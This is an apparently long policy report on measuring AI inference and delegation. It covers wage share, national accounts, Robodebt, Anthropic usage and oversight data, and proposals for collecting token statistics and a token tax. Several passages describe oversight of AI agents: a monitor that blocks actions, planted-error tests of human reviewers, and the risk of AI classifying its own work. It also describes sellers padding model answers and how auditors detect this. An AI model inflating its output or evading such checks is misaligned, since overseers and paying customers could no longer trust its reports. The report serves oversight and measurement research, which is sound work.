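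People need not become poorer, but their share of income shrinks. If replacing all human workers would take 100 units of compute and the economy already has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If the supply of compute grows to 9,900 units, output is 50 times as high and wages are unchanged, but workers receive 1 percent of income. The rest goes to the owners of the compute. In such an economy it would hardly matter whether statisticians measured compute or spending on it, because a unit would be worth the same in every use.

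Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, describes a distant limit whose conditions today's economy doesn't meet. AI can't yet do most whole jobs at any price. People still do bottleneck work, such as reviewing code before its release, so compute and labor depend on each other instead of adding up. The compute needed for a task is still changing quickly, whereas in the model it has settled. Restrepo also assumes perfect competition, in which compute and labor each earn exactly what they add to output. This doesn't hold when prices are set below cost or raised by scarcity.

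Compute is also far from abundant by his own figures. He estimates the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would perform about 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers. Replacing people's work may take much less compute than imitating their brains, but the comparison suggests how far away the limit could be.

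Some economists doubt the first assumption. In the commentary *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which human tasks can be endlessly complex, so automation advances forever without reaching all of them and workers can keep their share of income. Nottingham was drawn to this possibility but came to doubt that it would protect wages, because companies would have a strong reason to automate any task that still paid well.

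### AI capital in the national accounts

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for a 2026 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, deals with the current economy. It treats AI as a form of capital made up of software, data and computing power, and proposes two indicators of its spread. The first is the share of income that goes to this capital, which is related to AI's share of GDP. The second is the change in the capital's rental price, which is the cost of using one unit of it for a given period.

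National accounts currently obscure both. If an insurer buys servers and software, statisticians record an investment and count the income it generates as a return on the insurer's capital. If the insurer rents the same capability from a cloud company, they record the purchase of a service used up that year, and the profit appears in the software industry. The insurer depends on AI just as much either way. A few companies also make most of the investment in leading models, so a rise in the national figure may reflect changes at those companies rather than in the wider economy.

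The more surprising result concerns the link between the two indicators. In the simplest version of their model,

$$\frac{S_{AI}}{S_L} \propto \left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma - 1}$$

*S* is the share of income going to AI capital or to labor, *w* is the wage, *r* is the rental price of AI, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. When AI gets cheaper, its share of income rises if *σ* is greater than 1. If *σ* is less than 1, its share falls even though firms use more AI.

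Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software development. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of AI raises the amount used per worker by 78 percent but cuts AI's income relative to labor's by 82 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the same fall in price would raise the amount used 100-fold and AI's relative income 10-fold. Bontadini and colleagues warn that early data will understate the long-run response because firms need time to reorganize to make full use of AI. For now, AI use can rise even while its share of income is small or falling, so they want statisticians to track the price as well.

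### AI revenue and the world's wages

01.me's figure of $90 billion a year for the AI industry's revenue is unaudited and probably already too low, since the industry is growing fast. It may also count some money twice, because a company that sells a coding tool pays part of its revenue to the company whose model it uses. World labor income is roughly $60 trillion a year, if workers receive about half the value of everything the world produces. AI revenue is therefore about 0.15 percent of labor income, and would still be only 0.3 percent if true revenue were twice as high.

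It would be wrong to conclude that AI does 0.15 percent of the world's work. The share is a product:

$$\frac{\text{AI revenue}}{\text{labor income}} = x \times r$$

Here *x* is what people would have earned for the work AI does, as a share of labor income, and *r* is now the price of AI as a share of the wage for the same work. Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of an hour's debugging put *r* between 1 and 20 percent. *The Kitchen Loop* reports a monthly bill of about 2 percent of the cost of one senior engineer, but this excludes the time of the agents' human supervisors, who may do much of the work.

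| Price of AI as a share of the wage | What people would earn for the same work | Share of world labor income |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $90 billion | 0.15% |
| 10% | $900 billion | 1.5% |
| 2% | $4.5 trillion | 7.5% |

The lower rows are upper limits, because they assume all the revenue pays for work that somebody would otherwise have been paid to do. Much of it pays for homework, conversation and tasks nobody would have hired a person for. But revenue would stay at 0.15 percent of labor income even if AI did five times as much paid work, provided its price fell to a fifth of the current level.

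A low price can also hide dependence. Suppose the insurance office dismisses ten claims handlers who earned $500,000 a year between them and pays an AI company $10,000 a year to do their work. Its AI bill is trivial, but if the service stopped, the office would have to find ten people who still knew how to handle a claim. If the supplier instead raised the price twentyfold, the office would have to pay it or find those ten people.

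## Does more inference mean that more decisions are handed over?

More inference does not necessarily mean that more decisions are handed over, because an AI system uses about the same compute whether or not anyone reads its decisions. An inference total combines help that a person directs, work that a person checks, and decisions that nobody effectively reviews. People seem to delegate more in the uses of AI that take the most tokens, but some very consequential decisions take hardly any compute, and some of the most compute-intensive uses involve no decision.

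### Three degrees of delegation

In the boiler example, the chatbot gave the household directed help. An agent that asked before paying would be doing checked work, and one that paid without asking would be making an unreviewed decision.

AI output counts as directed help if a person must still choose and act after the AI has produced it. It counts as checked work under a stricter test, which requires that the person would notice an error she ought to notice and could correct it before it took effect. A decision that fails this second test is unreviewed, either because nobody looked or because the person who looked would have let the error through.

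Advice can also turn into an unreviewed decision. If the household always hires whichever firm the chatbot ranks first, it has handed over the choice of firm, even though it still makes the phone call.

*Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, a blog post for designers of AI products, uses a similar scale of avoidance, supervision and delegation, based on how far users trust AI with a task. Trust is fairly easy to observe, because users let an agent act without asking them first, but it is weaker evidence of whether a check works. The post suggests that novice programmers may delegate so much because they can't supervise a coding agent properly. A novice could read every line the agent wrote and still fail the test for checked work.

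### Cases where compute and decisions come apart

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to claim back welfare payments. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The average would be $500 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

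If each case took 1,000 operations, a generous estimate, all the cases together took about 4 × 10⁸, which one H100 could perform in less than a microsecond. The chatbot's comparison of three boiler quotes took more than a million times as many operations. Robodebt would add nothing to an inference total, because it didn't run a trained model. Yet for much of the time the scheme ran, no official checked the calculation before a letter went out, and people who objected had to find old payslips to prove the software wrong.

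Social media feeds involve far more choices. Suppose somebody opens an app ten times a day, and each time a small model scores 500 posts to decide which to show, using 10 million parameters per post. The day's 5,000 scores take 10¹¹ FLOP, half of what the chatbot in the boiler example uses for one token. Most such models don't process text in tokens, so a token count would leave them out.

Those 5,000 choices count as unreviewed decisions under the test because no person reviews them. Nearly all of them are trivial, though together they influence what people read about politics. If an analyst counted decisions instead of FLOP, the world's feeds would count for more than all its courts and welfare offices. A good measure of delegation would have to weight decisions by what is at stake, and those weights can't be derived from compute.

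In role-play, by contrast, somebody can spend an evening in a story with an invented character and use tens of thousands of tokens without delegating any work. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens. An automated classifier sorted a small sample of the prompts by subject. Role-play accounted for about half of the tokens that open-weight models processed, while programming grew during the year from about 11 percent of all tokens to more than half. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and hobbyists, so these shares may not apply elsewhere.

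An official who accepts every AI recommendation is harder to classify. Suppose she decides 200 housing applications a day, each with a recommendation from an AI. Officially, she makes all 200 decisions, but she may have stopped reading the applications months ago. If the recommendations are all correct, though, a careful official would also accept every one, so her record of agreement can't show whether she checks them.

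### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many people would see it as a good thing. The objection seems even more serious for inference compute than for adoption rates, because an adoption rate counts each user once, while one team running coding agents can use more compute than thousands of people asking for advice.

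Krueger would keep the adoption figures and add other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular way or industry. He suggests people may be more disempowered if they say they are, or if they are less able to predict what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular vision for a picture has more control than someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, a process he compares to curating.

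He also counts people as more disempowered if they merely rubber-stamp AI decisions. To test for this, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending overseers cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. In the housing office, a tester could slip 20 applications with obvious errors, such as an income with an extra zero, among the official's 1,000 a week. If she catches 18, she is checking, but if she catches only one, her estimated detection rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 25 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that she misses most of these errors. The test adds only 2 percent to her workload.

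A reply to the post points out that such tests will concentrate on errors that testers expect and can easily construct. They also leave out institutional incentives. An overseer may recognize an error but do nothing because she fears liability, or the institution may respond too slowly to matter. Robodebt supports this reply, since a royal commission documented that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might be unlawful. A better test would therefore follow each planted case until somebody corrected the decision, not just until somebody flagged it.

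### Does autonomy rise with tokens?

Anthropic publishes the most regular figures on types of use, based on conversations with its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) defines a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. The user may give a single instruction or follow up only to request changes, such as a more casual tone. In augmentation, the user collaborates with Claude on the task. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business uses through its API as automated, compared with about 50 percent of uses on its consumer site. By that November, augmentation was again more common on the consumer site, according to Anthropic (2026).

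An automated task may involve little decision-making. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of an automated request, but translations are among the outputs with the lowest autonomy scores, because the original text largely determines the result. A company that had AI translate a million manuals would raise the automated share while handing over few decisions.

The autonomy score, which rates how much Claude decides on its own from 1 to 5, comes closer to measuring delegation. It is highest for outputs like apps, games and presentations, where there are many ways to do the job. Average autonomy and median token use rise together across types of output, with a correlation of 0.68. This is the best evidence for inference as an indicator of delegation, although token use would account for less than half of the variation in autonomy in a simple linear model. The correlation also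 compares different kinds of output, such as apps and translations, so it doesn't show that a country whose token use doubles has delegated more. The same app may take twice as many tokens as it did a year earlier.

The product people use also affects how much they delegate. In Anthropic's chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Across all outputs, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the same mid-sized model, Sonnet.

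The same report contains evidence against the indicator. Work conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third, but their users also took 1.53 times as many turns, so the extra tokens came with more human involvement. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much and a short question about a dose may well matter more than a long table.

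### How often people step in

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. In 0.8 percent, the action appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions doubled and nothing else changed, the total number of calls would rise by less than 1 percent, which is too small to notice in a volume that grows several-fold a year.

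The 73 percent could be too high or too low. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved in a call, but that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many steps, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. People were involved in 67 percent of calls on the hardest tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest.

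Claude Code sessions give a fuller picture because Anthropic can follow them from start to finish. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This is plausible, because somebody who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can test software by running it, so the same habits might be much less safe in medicine or law.

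The rate of intervention is also ambiguous because it can fall for different reasons. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct, or because they had stopped paying attention. Researchers could distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether staff correct them.

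By August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any time on its main internal platform. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person. If one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports, then about one in every one to two million reached a person this way. Staff also see agents' work while doing their own jobs, so this is only part of the human oversight. The monitors are probably language models themselves, in which case closer monitoring would also increase total inference.

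### When people can't read it all

Economic theory gives a reason to expect unreviewed decisions to grow faster than inference. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that compute and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The share of AI output that people can afford to verify therefore shrinks. A company that skips verification saves money and leaves much of the risk to others, so deploying unverified systems can be rational for each company. Measured activity would then rise while human control declined.

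Growth in inference compute can badly understate, or overstate, growth in the number of decisions left unreviewed. Suppose an office can properly review 800 decisions a day and its AI system makes 1,000, leaving 200 unreviewed. If the system later makes 10,000 a day, the office leaves 9,200 unreviewed, 46 times as many. Inference compute would rise only tenfold if each decision took as much compute as before, but 200-fold if each took 20 times as much.

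*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so if the output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and setting up and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring (Business Today, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*).

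By August, interactive agents logged six hours for every hour employees worked. But agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so if the ratio counts whole sessions, they were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Like OpenAI's count of agent running time, the ratio does not measure output. The waiting can mean that many agents still stop for a person, but also that people are already too busy to answer them promptly.

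Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing it in junior jobs. At Anthropic, the junior share of the technical positions it hires for has fallen from 27 percent to 9 percent. This is only one unusual company, so it can't establish the trend, and its managers say they now look for judgment and autonomy more than technical knowledge. Catalini and colleagues also warn against having AI check AI, since the two may share blind spots. The company that He and colleagues studied already has AI review most of its code changes.

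### Companies that grade their own products

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does, alongside measures of agent oversight and compute allocation. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. At AL3 AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

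*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the automation level.

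The 26 percent is not a share of decisions. A person supervises work at AL4, but the index doesn't measure whether that supervision is effective enough for the work to count as checked rather than unreviewed. The speed of the rise may also be misleading. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 within a few months.

Claude also supplied the classifications in the Economic Index and the study of tool calls. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. It isn't obvious whether any bias would raise the scores for autonomy or for human involvement, since the first could help Anthropic sell Claude as capable and the second could reassure regulators. It would help if an outsider could repeat the classification on the same records.

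So far outsiders have had limited freedom to publish what they find. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose a method that relies less on a company's judgment of its own model. Without running the code that controls an agent, they score it for how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight the code provides. An inspector could use this method to check whether a payment requires approval, but not whether the person who approves it reads the request.

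### Short conversations about personal choices

Most of these measures concern work, but people also hand over choices in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper with two Anthropic employees among its four authors, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, rather than confirmed distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards. An action is distorted if it doesn't fit the person's own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, then submit the comment even though it misstates her position.

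The most common form of severe disempowerment potential, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which made up about 8 percent of use, than in software development, which made up about 40 percent and carried minimal risk. Because coding takes so many tokens, it counts most in a token total, even though this kind of disempowerment is rarest there.

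Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and say when to send each one, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me." They pressed send themselves, so by the first test they received directed help, but they had stopped choosing what to say and when. All of those messages together probably used fewer tokens than an agent uses to fix one software bug.

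Asking users may not reveal the problem. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the Economic Index, those who automated most were the most optimistic about their jobs and reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that people can lose skills while believing they are learning. These findings weaken Krueger's suggestion of relying partly on self-reports, though users could still express regret in interviews that they would not express in a rating at the end of a chat.

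*Who's in Charge?* also doesn't treat every lost skill as a loss of control. Somebody who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants. The argument from dependence gives more reason to worry about lost skills, because people who can no longer do without a service have less bargaining power with whoever provides it.

### What to add to the total

*The Agentic Economy* notes that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human override don't yet exist. Four additions to an inference total would help, some more than others.

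Of the four measures, the share of inference used by agents is the easiest to estimate, because providers can recognize requests that call tools. It is also the weakest, because a coding agent whose every change goes through tests and human review adds as much to it as one that works unsupervised.

Actions with effects outside the system, such as sending a letter, changing a medical record or signing a contract, are closer to decisions. Counting them would exclude rereading and role-play. Providers can see when an action is requested but can't always tell whether the request is real or part of a test, so the organizations that use the agents would have to confirm the figures.

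A count of outside actions becomes much more informative when combined with the rate of human review and the results of planted errors. A rough estimate of the number of unreviewed actions is

$$U = X(1 - rd)$$

where *X* is the number of actions with outside effects, *r* the share that a person must approve, and *d* the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and correct in time. The table applies this to two imaginary countries with the same inference total.

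| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Agents' share of tokens | 80% | 30% |
| Actions with outside effects per day | 2 million | 20 million |
| Share that a person must approve | 90% | 40% |
| Planted errors caught and corrected | 80% | 10% |
| Unreviewed actions per day | 560,000 | 19.2 million |

Country B has 34 times as many unreviewed actions as country A, although agents use a much smaller share of its tokens than of A's. The formula assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, and it gives a decision about a parking permit the same weight as one about a prison sentence.

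Spending without approval, one of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose, would partly correct for that, because a $50,000 order would count 10,000 times as much as a $5 one. A payment system could record whether a person or an agent released each payment. But spending measures refusals poorly. If an AI system wrongly rejects a $50,000 insurance claim, the office spends nothing, so the rejection never appears in the figures.

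Governments would also have to decide whether these counts cover only AI. If a welfare office repeated Robodebt with a spreadsheet, all four additions would stay at zero unless the count of outside actions included every automated decision.

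## Who could collect inference statistics?

The companies that run AI models already record most of the data needed for an inference total, but no government except China's appears to publish such a total or require companies to report the underlying figures. Possible collectors range from model developers to tax offices and private researchers. The collectors with the most detailed records have a stake in the result, while the public authorities that can demand figures mostly have data on electricity, imports or sales.

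### What model developers record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four companies count tokens for every request. Anthropic gives separate counts for input, output, text written to the cache, text read from it, and reasoning. Most of the published totals in the second section don't state whether they include cached tokens, so developers could clear up much of the confusion by adding up counts they already have. Ansari thinks companies could soon manage this kind of accounting if a regulator required it.

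Developers can't measure how much inference people run on an open-weight model after downloading it, and they rarely know whether a task replaced a person's work. They also have reasons to overstate their totals when they are about to sell shares and to understate them when they face a tax on tokens.

### What a cloud company can learn without reading anything

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, should keep records for regulators and verify what their customers report. It mainly concerns training very powerful models, but the same records are also relevant to inference.

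A provider's bills show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and the customer would find them hard to falsify. Providers also measure power use and network traffic to keep their machines running, and some track how busy each chip is. They normally can't see customers' code or data.

A compute provider can estimate how much inference a customer runs fairly well in FLOP, but only poorly in tokens. Billing records alone give an upper limit. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If they ran at 5 to 30 percent of full speed, the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, they performed between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴. Counters on the chips could narrow that range considerably. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that many operations would correspond to between 6.5 and 39 trillion tokens, but the provider usually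 doesn't know which model the customer runs.

A cloud provider also has to distinguish inference from training. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging a lot of data with each other but little with the outside world, whereas a service with customers constantly exchanges data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on records from more than 3,000 jobs. Those classifiers sorted AI jobs by model design, which is a slightly different problem, and researchers had run most of the jobs themselves under controlled conditions. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

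A classifier can make more errors when it is used to compile statistics than when it is used to accuse someone. If inference is really 80 percent of computing and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of inference and 5 percent of everything else, the measured share is 77 percent. The trial answers that models write during training are a more serious problem, because producing them could look to the provider just like serving users. Network traffic is only indirect evidence of purpose, so the provider would also need a declaration from the customer running the model.

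Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover companies that use their own data centers, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling the work internal. Google and Meta would then be reporting on themselves. Their reports would lack the main advantage of asking a compute provider, which is that the provider is independent of the company using the compute.

### The proposals of 2024 and their fate

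In 2024, computing policy researchers discussed four ways for governments to see who has large amounts of compute and what they do with it. A government could estimate this from public information, require cloud companies and developers to report heavy use, keep an international registry of advanced chips, or monitor workloads with techniques that keep their content private. These proposals were tentative and aimed mostly at finding the developers of powerful models, and none was designed to measure delegation.

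Estimates from public information have progressed most, since Epoch AI and others now publish them regularly. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and large training runs, but the government has since revoked it.

The proposed chip registry does not seem to have been created. It would record each transfer of an advanced chip, perhaps using an identifier built into the hardware, to show where the world's computing capacity is. Chip makers already know how many chips they sell and to whom, but they can't tell whether a chip is running a chatbot or sitting in a warehouse until a power supply is available. A reseller who has sent chips to a country barred from buying them also has a reason to lie about it.

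Private monitoring has made technical progress. Some chips can now run a program in a sealed environment and produce a cryptographic statement of what ran there. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years from being used to check inference, because cloud companies offer the hardware feature but none of the four compared offers it through its model service.

### Electricity, taxes and surveys

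Electricity regulators could rely on meters that are already widely trusted. Under EU rules that Heim and colleagues describe, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report how much energy they use and how much data enters and leaves. But these reports don't separate training from inference.

Converting energy to tokens adds another uncertainty. *Photons = Tokens* assumes 0.0005 watt-hours per token. OpenAI's fleet had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If half of that ran inference around the clock, it would have used about 23 gigawatt-hours a day, enough for 46 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for a few months earlier was 19 trillion a day. The two figures are reasonably close, but 0.0005 is an average across very different tasks. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of 134 published estimates of energy use, covers everything from short chat answers to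 agents and labels each estimate by method. Researchers measured the energy for some estimates and multiplied a token count by a standard factor for others. Using the second kind to convert electricity back into tokens would be circular.

Tax offices can audit and can fine people who lie, but the data they would collect depends on the tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many possible taxes, including ones on data-center electricity, cloud computing, chip imports, AI revenue and tokens. A chip tariff would produce records of imports, and a revenue tax would produce records of sales. Of these taxes, only the token tax would require anyone to count inference. It is still a proposal in the United States. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in June that some progressives were promoting it, and by September there was a bill. *A new bill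 would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the bill as an excise tax to pay for housing, infrastructure and care work if AI causes mass unemployment.

In many countries, businesses must answer a statistical office's questions, but they may not know how much inference they use. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) deals with companies that have to estimate the emissions from AI services they buy. Most of these companies base their estimates on what they spent. An office that surveyed AI's customers would probably get decent figures for spending but guesses for tokens, so it would do better to ask the sellers.

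Private research groups cannot compel companies to disclose data, so they rely on public statements, leaks and whatever companies choose to share. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 25 trillion tokens a week for OpenRouter, the marketplace behind the study of 100 trillion tokens. That is 3.6 trillion a day, less than 1 percent of Exponential View's world estimate. OpenRouter's data is a useful sample of developers' habits but far too small and unusual to represent a country.

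| Collector | What it sees | What it misses | Legal power | Reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Tokens of each type, by request | Downloaded models; effect on human work | None over other companies | To impress investors or reduce tax |
| Compute providers | Chips, hours, power, network traffic | Tokens, model, purpose | Only what contracts or laws give them | To keep customers or hide their own use |
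| Chip makers or a registry | Sales and transfers | Whether chips run, and for what | A registry would need a law or treaty | To conceal forbidden sales |
| Electricity and data-center regulators | Energy and capacity by site | Training versus inference; small sites | Can require reports | Operators may want to avoid charges |
| Tax authorities | Taxable sales | Free, exempt and internal use | Audits and fines | Sellers pay less if they declare less |
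| Statistical offices | Whatever they ask about | What respondents don't know | Often compulsory surveys | Governments may want an impressive figure |
| Private research groups | Public or donated data | Most private use | None | To please funders or keep access |

A statistical office could probably do this best, by collecting token counts from developers and comparing them with compute providers' records. It would quickly catch a developer that claimed more tokens than its chips could process. Underreporting would be harder to catch, because a developer could say that its model was larger than outsiders thought.

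### A tax that would also count

*Position*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a token tax. It is the most developed plan that would require someone to count tokens, though its purpose is to raise revenue. The tax would be a percentage of what the seller charges for tokens, due in the country where the customer is. Tokens bought by a customer in Greece would count there even if the data center was in Virginia. A statistic of delegation should also assign tokens to the customer's country, because the customer is the one delegating the work.

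A company that sells a trillion tokens in a month at $2 per million takes in $2 million and would owe $200,000 under a 10 percent tax. If it declared only 600 billion tokens, it would save $80,000. Irwin and colleagues propose that the compute provider check the declaration, in up to three stages, and report the confirmed total to the government.

The provider starts with a black-box count, in which it compares the company's declared tokens with its own usage logs, without access to the model's workings. If this fails, the company pays tax based on an average, an idea taken from Norway's taxation of oil. For example, if the logs show 500 million requests of a kind that normally takes 2,000 tokens, the company owes tax on a trillion tokens, whatever it declared. The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the company has to open the whole process of generating answers to an outside auditor.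 Companies will resist this because it exposes their trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so at present the tax would depend on the third. Using an average number of tokens per request would also make the statistic less accurate, though this matters little for revenue. If agents tripled the tokens in a typical request before officials updated the average, the official total would miss two-thirds of the tokens.

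The exemptions are a bigger problem for measuring delegation. The tax would apply only to final consumption, and only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. A household that buys a boiler through an agent would pay it, but an insurance office that replaces its claims handlers with AI would not, because its AI is an input to another product. Yet the argument from dependence is mainly about organizations like the insurance office. Tax returns could still capture this use if sellers had to declare exempt sales as well as taxed ones, which would take little extra work once they had set up the counting.

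### Making one token equal another

Even an accurately reported total combines tokens that represent different amounts of work. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language as well as the tokenizer. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 30 in another language, speakers of the second language would appear to delegate 50 percent more work while delegating the same amount.

Irwin and colleagues would set a separate tax rate for each family of models and adjust for language. They are less concerned about differences between tokenizers, since a tax would give companies a reason to make tokenizers more efficient. Such improvements would be a problem for statistics, because they would lower the token count without any change in use. One remedy is to run a fixed collection of texts through each tokenizer and convert all counts to a common unit. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) goes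 further and proposes metering inference as a utility, independently of the model. Even with these adjustments, a token from a weak model would not be worth as much as one from a strong model.

### Checking a seller's count

Because customers pay by the token, a dishonest seller can gain by reporting tokens that the model never generated. Hidden reasoning makes this easy because customers are billed for reasoning that only the seller can see. *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that existing audits check a proxy for the true count and rely on evidence the seller controls. The seller can often run the audit privately before reporting a count, and adjust the count until it passes.

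A tax creates the opposite temptation. The seller in Irwin and colleagues' account wants to overcharge its customers and under-report to the state, and would have to keep both numbers plausible. Tax officials could compare the seller's tax declaration with a sample of customers' bills, without needing access to the model.

Sellers can also pad the model's answers. Chen and colleagues tested five methods on four open-weight models, including adding a hidden instruction to give fuller explanations and retraining the model to ramble. Each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. The model does generate these extra tokens and the bill is correct, so even a perfect count would include them.

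If a service that produces 5 percent of a country's output tokens padded its answers to ten times their length, the national output count would rise by 45 percent.

Chen and colleagues found a way to detect padding from outside a service. The auditor asks a question normally, then asks it again with an added nudge toward a longer answer. The nudge lengthens an honest service's answer much more than a padded one's, because the padded service's model is already less likely to stop. In their tests, the method detected about 85 percent of padding and wrongly flagged honest services less than 2 percent of the time. It then flagged seven of 15 commercial services. At the measured error rate, 15 honest services should have produced fewer than one flag. The flags don't prove fraud, however, since Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers as padding, including one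 a company added in good faith.

### How much would be missing

No collector would have complete data, and the size of the gaps is mostly guesswork. Chip figures give a rough idea of how much a survey of the largest developers would miss. The five developers that Epoch AI studied used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each of Nvidia's 3.4 million newest Blackwell chips counts as 2.5 H100s, and these chips made up 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, the world total was about 21 million H100-equivalents. On those assumptions, the five developers used less than a third of the total. The rest includes chips used by Chinese developers and by cloud customers of every size, as well as chips that weren't yet running.

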